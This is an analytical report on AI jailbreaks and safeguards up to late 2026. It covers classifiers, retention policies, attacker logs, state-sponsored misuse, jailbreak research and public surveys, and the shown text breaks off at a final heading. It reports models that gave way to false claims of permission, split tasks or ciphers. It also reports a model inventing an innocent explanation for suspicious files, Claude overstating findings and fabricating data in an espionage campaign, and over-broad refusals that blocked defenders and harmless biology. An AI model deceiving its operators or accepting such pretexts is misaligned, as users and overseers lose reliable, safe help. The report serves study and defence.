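Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to release Fable 5 with a crude filter. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and in biology the harmful and useful versions of a task can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months,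 even from the many people who had no interest in biology.

On August 7, 2026, the company announced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with a biology course.

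Professional biologists gained much less from the update, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the update "a careful bet".

The 85% figure is also less precise than it looks. In the August post, it refers to all biology fallbacks, but in the announcement of Fable 5.1, it refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say how often, so readers can't tell how much protection, if any, was lost.

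### Patterns that appear only over time

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss an attack spread over several. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

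Counting flags per account can separate attackers who probe repeatedly from ordinary users far better than any single flag can. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests has less than a one in ten million chance of being flagged ten or more times, while a program that tries hundreds of variations on a forbidden request may be flagged dozens of times.

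This reasoning is weak because innocent users don't always trigger the filter at random. A virologist triggers it repeatedly for the same legitimate reason, so a simple count makes her look like an attacker. Someone has to review her requests or know who she is to tell the difference.

Developers respond to such patterns by closing accounts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company "offboards" users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. It rewards people who report universal jailbreaks, and TIME reported one payment of $25,000 for a technique that Anthropic then blocked.

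Monitoring has also caught users whose individual requests looked legitimate. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes people who disguised their location and the purpose of their work. One reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic blocked them because of their overall pattern of activity.

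Gleave considers account bans a weak defence for now. Anthropic does not allow people in China to open accounts, yet he said everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the newest model. Attackers would forfeit the deposit with each ban and soon lose a lot of money, while honest users would not have to prove who they are.

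### Thirty days of stored conversations

A developer has to store requests to look for patterns across them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began storing prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its most capable models, including Fable 5. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because the company already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic discarded each conversation after processing it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the new rule overrode those agreements for these models and that businesses could not opt out.

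Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

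These limits did not satisfy everyone. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties about who may hold their clients' information, and a promise not to look at it does not fulfill those duties. In a risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could hurt the business.

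OpenAI took the opposite position in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. In this system, automated software looks for patterns across a business customer's requests. The text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse.

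Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after it took effect, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative, a monitoring tool that more than 100 companies helped design and that leaves the data in the customer's own cloud. The tool scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends alerts to the customer.

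The two designs differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to restrict an account, while Anthropic leaves the review to the customer's own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Customer review works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model. In their announcements, neither company says how much misuse its private system catches or misses compared with ordinary monitoring.

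In November 2026 the 30-day rule still applied by default, including to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible businesses can use these models without retention until the new system reaches them. Classifiers screen their traffic in real time, and under these agreements Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results but not the conversations. It should therefore be able to notice an account that is flagged many times, but not an attack made up of requests that each looked harmless.

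### Wider access for people a developer has checked

A filter that cannot distinguish a virologist from a terrorist by their questions might work better with information about who is asking. Since 2025, Anthropic has exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after staff checked that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

Anthropic now runs two formal programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives people who do defensive security work access to certain models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, does the same for biologists and offers Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. OpenAI's equivalent for biology is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company and pass a review of their safety and security controls.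 OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

These programmes help only the blocked researchers who are admitted to them. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it said it was working with the government to extend access abroad. A graduate student, a small foreign laboratory or a volunteer who maintains free software is less likely to pass an institutional review than a drug company. Each exemption also gives attackers a reason to steal the exempted account.

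Blocking defenders can directly weaken security. According to Cognitive Revolution's summary of the interview, after one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, closed models would not assist with analysing the break-in, even for defence, so OpenAI had to use an open-weight one for its investigation.

### What other developers have built

OpenAI's filters are broadly similar to Anthropic's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of its two larger models and can interrupt an answer. Other systems scan certain conversations as they happen or look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. OpenAI's preview of the model also lists account signals and different levels of access for different users.

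OpenAI and Anthropic both use a first check that takes less compute than the second. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first check flags every conversation about a sensitive subject, such as biology, and sends it to the second check. Anthropic's first check flags signs of harm or a jailbreak instead. A subject filter may be harder to get past with a polite tone, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second check.

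Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepted some disruption to harmless use in exchange for stronger cybersecurity safeguards. It reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they would also disrupt harmless use. It did not say how much of the additional blocked activity was harmless. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, whereas Fable 5 switches models for them.

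SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test that uses benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, so a model fails if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The best-performing models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, and they need both their own training and outer filters to do it.

The most useful evidence on Google and xAI comes from outside tests rather than trials of their own filters. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were well protected in biology and poorly protected elsewhere. Gleave guessed that chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives had never been a small team's top priority, since each subject needs its own training data and experts to check it. Developers also disagree about what is urgent. Gleave described reporting a universal jailbreak that one company treated as an emergency, after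 another had said a similar finding was not on its "road map".

Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer if he could have only one layer. He said a jailbroken model's reasoning tends to contain explicit harmful plans, even when the prompt was disguised. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which would also give the monitor more reasoning to check. He prefers a few strong defences to many weak ones because attacks that get past one weak filter often get past the next.

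### Models that anyone can download

None of these filters protects an open-weight model once someone runs it on their own computer. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. On that view, Anthropic's filters hinder the biologists they block, while a determined attacker can avoid the filters by using an open-weight model.

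The objection is strongest where a free model can already do the job, and weaker for tasks that only the most capable hosted models can perform. Anthropic gives the latter reason for its biology filter, saying that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The tasks that only hosted models can perform will change as open-weight models improve, and a developer that never revisits its filters will end up blocking help that people can get from a model they download.

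Protection for open-weight models has to be in the parameters. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbreak exposes less of it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and Gleave says independent researchers have confirmed that the method works. He says most developers have not adopted it because it means changing the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI has set aside $2 million in grants for research on making open-weight models safer.

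## Who jailbreaks models in practice and what they obtain

Unlike authorized testers, criminals and government hackers don't report how they jailbreak models. Outsiders learn about their jailbreaks mostly from files they failed to hide and from reports by the companies whose models they used.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log prompts on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published an analysis of logs from attackers' machines. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Exclusive: Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

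Talos calls its collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it includes. It gives counts only for individual cases, such as 64 sessions from one operator and two very long ones from another.

Most of the attackers got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, usually just by claiming to have permission. Many said they owned the equipment they were attacking, and the model accepted the claim. Others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some split a project into harmless-looking pieces, chose neutral wording, or saved a claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory so that it applied to every later conversation.

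The safeguards did not always fail, but they often responded too late or gave way when the attacker insisted.

| Attacker | How the model responded | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool that floods websites with traffic | Accepted that the user was testing their own network, then objected once the tool existed | A basic working tool; the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
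| Bulk-email operator | Objected, then accepted an unverified claim that the recipients were former users | A working but error-prone mailing system |
| Spanish-speaking attacker targeting apps inside Telegram | Refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model | One app's database, with more than 1,300 users |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly legitimate | Refused some attacks without written permission, but went ahead with others after a bare claim of ownership | About 1.9 million password guesses and no login |
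| Chinese-speaking operator who called the work a contest | Carried out more than 4,200 actions | Recordings from live camera services, but no control of the server |

In the email case, the model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had not signed up. When the operator said they were old users of the site, the model reversed its view. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

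Some of the people in the logs were probably honest. One gave the model a written list of the systems a bug bounty allowed them to test, and Talos judged this person to be a legitimate researcher. In less clear cases, the model often asked for proof of authorisation before continuing. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that "the models are in a tough spot", since people who look for software flaws for a living need their help. Genuine testers make the same claims as criminals, and the model usually can't check them. Verification programmes like those at Anthropic and OpenAI are one way to address this problem.

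Nobody can convert Talos's "most" into a success rate without a total number of attempts. The sample also consists of people careless enough to leave their files exposed, who may use cruder methods than attackers who cover their tracks. Talos says the problem was not specific to one model or platform, but it does not break down the results by model, so readers can't tell from the logs whether a plain claim of permission would work on the best-protected models. The logs' main advantage over a developer's own report is that they include misuse the developer may never have noticed.

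### What developers see on their own services

A false claim of permission also worked in an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually.

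Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking in. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

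Other attackers changed their story only after a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The attacker then claimed to be a contestant in a hacking competition, got useful help, and used the same pretext for many later requests. Google notes that these prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

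An Iranian state-sponsored group posed to Gemini as a student with a final project, or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. It also asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI found accounts trying to build password stealers and a tool for controlling other people's computers, and linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups. OpenAI said its models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". An attacker can still ask for components that do have a legitimate application, as many attackers in the Talos logs did.

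Much misuse may need no jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, and a request to translate a friendly message or draft a political post can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who appeared to use several models, generally to speed up work they were already doing.

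Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives the closest thing to a refusal rate for a real attacker. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building spyware. The safeguards were less consistent when the attacker split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. The nine-in-ten figure comes from one attacker, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude refuses others.

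A group in northern Yemen used the same approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

Strong safeguards on one model can lead people to use another. A researcher who had disguised their location spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and does not claim that the researcher intended harm. In another case, a platform used by dozens of life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform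 in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. That is consistent with the stronger safeguards on Fable 5, but the public could use it for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

Developers' reports include only the misuse that developers detect, and some attackers are well hidden. One hacktivist used only stolen API keys for a month, so the traffic seemed to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners. (API keys are codes that give a customer's software access to a model.) The platform for life scientists used a service under which Anthropic did not retain conversations.

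The number of banned accounts does not show how many people abuse a model. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those with enough detail for a thorough study. Even a complete count would depend on what share of abusers the company catches. A developer that catches half of 1,000 abusers and one that catches all of 500 would both report 500 bans.

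The publishers also have their own interests. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, and any developer would rather describe an operation it stopped than one it missed. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if companies conclude they can't rely on a model's safeguards. The reports are still good evidence that certain methods work, particularly since Cisco, Google and Anthropic all describe attackers who posed as legitimate testers or contestants.

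### From shared prompts to paid bounties

Hobbyists were easier to study because they published their methods. In *"Do Anything Now"*, first released in 2023, Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 user accounts that had kept improving such prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

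Writing a new jailbreak did not take much expertise either. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to try, and they often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Neither study measured how many ordinary users attempt jailbreaks.

Jailbreak prompts copied from forums are now much less likely to work on the best-protected models. None of the 30 public jailbreaks that one tester tried on single requests worked on Claude Fable 5. But hundreds of FAR.AI's attacks, built largely from public techniques, still worked on the less protected Grok 4.5 in July 2026.

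Developers also now pay for jailbreaks that hobbyists might once have posted for free. Anthropic researchers assembled 28 jailbreaks for a study in 2026, and 15 of them came from the company's bug bounty. Paying for them gives developers a chance to fix a weakness before it spreads, but it also makes public collections a poorer guide to what skilled people can do than they were in 2023.

Less has changed for requests with a plausible legitimate purpose. The attackers in Talos's logs and the participants in Yu and colleagues' study often succeeded without special knowledge of language models. In the Wharton experiments on persuasion, ordinary social tactics could also change a model's answer to a borderline request.

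### How much ability survives a jailbreak

An attacker who gets past a refusal still needs a correct answer. In earlier experiments, jailbroken models answered less accurately, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". If this loss were always large, a successful jailbreak would be much less useful than it seems.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Their 28 jailbreaks came from bug bounties, expert red-teamers and published research. They applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology, and compared the scores with those for the same questions without a jailbreak. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, since a determined attacker would also look for the most effective wording.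 They calculated

relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak.

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, it loses 20 percentage points, or 25% of its original accuracy.

Jailbreaking lowered Haiku 4.5's test scores by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points), compared with 7.7% (7.1 points) for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

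Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the request. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they had little chance of answering it. Jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play, usually reduced the accuracy of models above Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%.

The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that required the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task that required the model to act, not just answer questions, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

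A cipher complicated enough to get past a classifier can also make the model less capable. Some complex ciphers got 52–92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, but the model lost about a third of its ability. The UK institute's automated attack got 92–100% of the prompts past the classifiers on three protected models, but those models lost less than 5% of their ability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when developers argue that a model is safe, they should not assume that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

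Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against the company's current classifiers, so an attacker could not use them on a protected product, however little they reduce the model's ability. The result is more relevant to the attackers in Talos's logs, who mostly made their claims in plain language. The study did not test those claims, but its results for other ordinary-language jailbreaks suggest that the loss of ability would be small for simple questions. It is less clear that the loss would be small for long hacking tasks, because the preliminary trial found a 40% loss.

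### From an answer to a harm

Attackers often failed even when a model cooperated fully. In the espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Talos found that an attacker's skill largely determined how much they gained. Novices could assemble malicious tools that technically worked, but they struggled to improve or repair them. The bulk-email operator, who understood email but not programming, spent much of five sessions having the model fix faults that its earlier changes had introduced. Skilled attackers built systems that could break into networks without a human operator.

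Attackers can also fail because of events outside the chat. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Most of the influence campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report reached few real people. Anthropic could not track the material directly once it left the company's service, so it judged the campaigns' reach from public sources and other companies' data.

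Other operations did serious damage. Attackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used Claude in operations that included stealing more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The hacktivist with the stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Google has reported that it identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with the help of AI. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

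It is harder to establish how much of this damage depended on a jailbreak. A French-speaking attacker used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 internet hosts and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them. Talos recovered the attacker's files but no conversations with the model, so nobody can tell whether it refused any requests. Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its case studies don't compare the attackers with similar ones working without AI.

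The attacker who targeted Telegram apps spent a long time trying to get help from a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the job quickly. A stronger safeguard on the first model would not have protected the people whose data the attacker took.

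## What surveys and news coverage show about public understanding

Most people learn about jailbreaks from the news and their own conversations with chatbots, rather than from attackers' logs or developers' system cards. Whether someone has heard the word "jailbreak" doesn't show whether they have tried one, and people can believe that safeguards are weak without knowing why they fail.

Pollsters appear to have measured only one of these four things directly.

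| What a person might know or do | Direct measurement | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of jailbreaks | Apparently none | Surveys of how much people have heard about chatbots |
| Has tried one | A 2024 survey of weekly chatbot users in the UK | The same survey |
| Believes that safeguards hold | Apparently none | Polls on trust in AI companies |
| Knows why safeguards fail | Apparently none | A poll question on how a chatbot produces its answers |

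### People who push back after a refusal

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked ordinary users in Britain whether they had ever tried to get round a chatbot's refusal. They screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

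Of those adults, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week. Only they could take the main survey, and 1,043 completed it. The researchers removed 137 who had failed a quality check, rushed through the questions or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906.

The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task". It then asked people who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something "it intentionally refused to at first", and if so, why.

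Of the 351 people who had encountered at least one refusal, 231, or about two in three, had tried to get the answer anyway. Of these, 114 had tried once and 117 several times.

The 231 make up 25.5% of the 906 users. Grosse and Ebert also give the figure as 28%, because they base their percentages for these questions on 834 people, and at one point they round it up to "nearly a third".

It would be easy to misread this as a quarter of all British adults. The survey supports a much lower number:

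35.7% weekly users × 25.5% who had tried ≈ 9% of adults.

This assumes that the 906 were typical of weekly users. The true share of all adults could be higher, since Grosse and Ebert did not ask people who used chatbots less often. It may also have changed since 2024. More people use chatbots now, but some newer models refuse fewer harmless requests, so users have fewer refusals to push back against.

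People could choose more than one motive, and the three listed were almost equally common. Exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits was chosen by 129 people, fun or entertainment by 121, and getting particular information by 120. One person added that they had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

Grosse and Ebert did not ask what information people wanted, so the 120 people could include someone looking for a drug recipe and someone checking a detail for a crime novel.

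Men made up 73% of those who had tried jailbreaking, compared with 57% of the whole sample. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried, while age made no significant difference. In a statistical model that combined such characteristics, none reliably predicted who had tried.

### Why few of them would call it jailbreaking

Grosse and Ebert expected that many people would jailbreak a model without realising it, so they asked about the behaviour without using the word "jailbreak". Three volunteers who tested an early draft still found the questions on this subject unclear, and Grosse and Ebert rewrote them.

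Grosse and Ebert conclude that many users are jailbreakers, "most likely without referring to themselves as such". This is a plausible inference, but the survey never asked people what they called it. Someone who rewords a question after a refusal may think they are clearing up a misunderstanding. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may be a better description in most cases.

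Their definition is also broad, since it covers any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. If a jailbreak is defined more narrowly as a way of prompting that works, some of the 231 people never jailbroke anything. The survey did not ask respondents whether they succeeded or what methods they used.

Some of the refusals may not have come from safeguards. When asked how they had recognised a refusal, 47 people said the chatbot had shown an error. The total could therefore include users who simply tried again after a malfunction.

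If a quarter of regular users have pushed back against a refusal, one such attempt gives developers who look for suspicious accounts very weak evidence of bad intent. Grosse and Ebert point out that playful behaviour can be hard to distinguish from a real attack. They suggest that companies might offer a less restricted experimental mode for some uses instead of defending strictly against every attempt.

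### How much Americans have heard

No comparable survey of attempts seems to exist for the United States, but good evidence exists on how many Americans use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 49% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used one. ChatGPT was by far the most common, at 44%. Only 6% used Claude, the subject of some of the most detailed published jailbreak tests.

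Pew also asked how much people had heard or read about AI, and 48% said a lot, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all. For chatbots, the figures were 44%, 43% and 13%. Awareness of chatbots had grown quickly. In August 2024, 28% had heard a lot about them and 28% had heard nothing.

Someone who has heard nothing about chatbots is unlikely to know how people get past their safeguards, so these answers put a rough upper limit of 87% on the share of people who could have known about chatbot jailbreaks. They do not show how many of that 87% did know, since a person could have heard a lot about homework, jobs and data centres without hearing about jailbreaks.

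Even regular chatbot users may have no experience of the safeguards. In the UK survey, 58% of the weekly users who answered said that a chatbot had never refused them anything.

People who avoid chatbots may have thought about safeguards even less, but Pew's questions do not show whether this is true. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main reasons non-users gave were lack of interest, privacy concerns and doubts about accuracy. Pew had offered them five possible reasons, which did not include misuse by other people.

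### What Americans want chatbots to refuse

In early April 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,082 US citizens whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do various things. Each person saw a random 10 of the 15 items, so roughly 720 people answered each one. The table shows selected results from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026).

| Task | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
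|---|---|---|---|
| Make sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% | 8% |
| Give instructions for self-harm or encourage it | 4% | 86% | 9% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% | 8% |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% | 13% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% | 17% |
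| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 17% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% | 26% |
| Advise on investments and finance | 39% | 34% | 25% |

The question is about what tools should do, so it doesn't measure whether people think the safeguards work. A respondent who wanted drug recipes forbidden might have assumed that chatbots already refuse to give them, or read that chatbots sometimes provide them. "Allowed" is also vague, since it could refer to a law, a company's policy or a technical block.

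Opposition to weapons instructions was 10 points lower than opposition to drug instructions. The survey question did not specify a type of weapon, and some people may have been thinking of hunting rifles, so the gap does not mean that Americans worry less about biological weapons than about drugs.

Most surprisingly, more than half of Americans, if their answers are taken literally, would stop a chatbot from giving even general medical information, although 30% in the same poll had asked AI for health advice. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 so that the model could explain symptoms and lab results. Some respondents may have misread the poll item, which described information "without providing definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans". Opposition was only slightly higher, at 59%, for an item on providing definitive diagnoses.

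### Whether people believe that safeguards work

As of early December 2026, no widely reported poll appears to have asked directly whether people can bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The Pew and YouGov surveys both took place before the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 made jailbreaks front-page news, so they cannot show whether that news affected public awareness.

The main published results of several later polls concern other worries. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. That fear is related to jailbreaking, but people can fear misuse without having a view on how hard it is to get past a model's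 refusal.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an October AP-NORC poll, which found that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

Polls on trust are slightly more relevant. In Pew's February survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a June CNN poll, according to Good Morning America, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. But someone who distrusts OpenAI over privacy or jobs may still assume that ChatGPT would never explain how to make a bomb.

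Digital Trends' *Most people distrust AI and want regulation, says new survey* described a 2023 poll in which 39% of 2,063 US adults considered current AI technology "safe and secure". Those who didn't could have been thinking of malware, disinformation or data leaks, so the result doesn't show whether they knew about jailbreaking.

A good survey question about safeguards would be hard to write. If pollsters asked only whether anyone can get past them, a respondent could correctly say yes out of general cynicism. Pollsters would learn more by asking how likely it is that a person with no technical training could get instructions for a weapon from a particular chatbot in one afternoon. The correct answer depends on the model and the weapon, and pollsters could compare people's estimates with the results of expert tests.

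### Whether people know why safeguards fail

To understand why jailbreaks work, people need some idea of how chatbots produce answers, and many misunderstand this. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what a tool like ChatGPT does when given a question, 45% of respondents thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

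An AI model has no list of stored answers to delete from, and refusal training only makes harmful answers less likely. Someone who thinks of the model as a database would probably expect the company to delete the dangerous entries, and would see each jailbreak as carelessness, an entry that somebody forgot to remove. Very few people who start from that idea could work out how refusal training actually works, however many news stories they read.

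People's ratings of their own AI knowledge are an unreliable measure of what they know. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey included a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do, and only 24% of respondents got 12 or more right. People who claimed advanced knowledge or frequently used AI tended to hold views similar to those of people with low scores. The published quiz results include no item on jailbreaks, though fewer than half of respondents correctly judged whether AI can deceive people.

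### 2023: a hobby for enthusiasts

Early news stories treated jailbreaking mainly as a curiosity. Fortune ran Metz's April 2023 Bloomberg report under a headline that compared jailbreaking to a video game but also mentioned "real-world dangers". In Malaysia, The Star ran the same report as *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023), a headline that left out the dangers.

By the summer of 2024, about a quarter of Britain's weekly chatbot users had tried to get round a refusal, most of them probably without joining a community of jailbreakers. Metz described jailbreakers as "a small but growing number of people", which was fair for those who wrote and shared elaborate prompts, but a reader could have concluded that only enthusiasts did it.

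The lock-picking example could also have made the stakes seem permanently low, although Metz mentioned weapons too. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told her that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior" that others could put to less playful uses. She compared the hobbyists to the people who manipulated telephone networks in the 1950s. Their motives may be similar, but chatbots become more capable with each new model. If a trick that once got lock-picking instructions still worked on a stronger model, it could get much more dangerous help.

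### May 2025: every chatbot is easy to break

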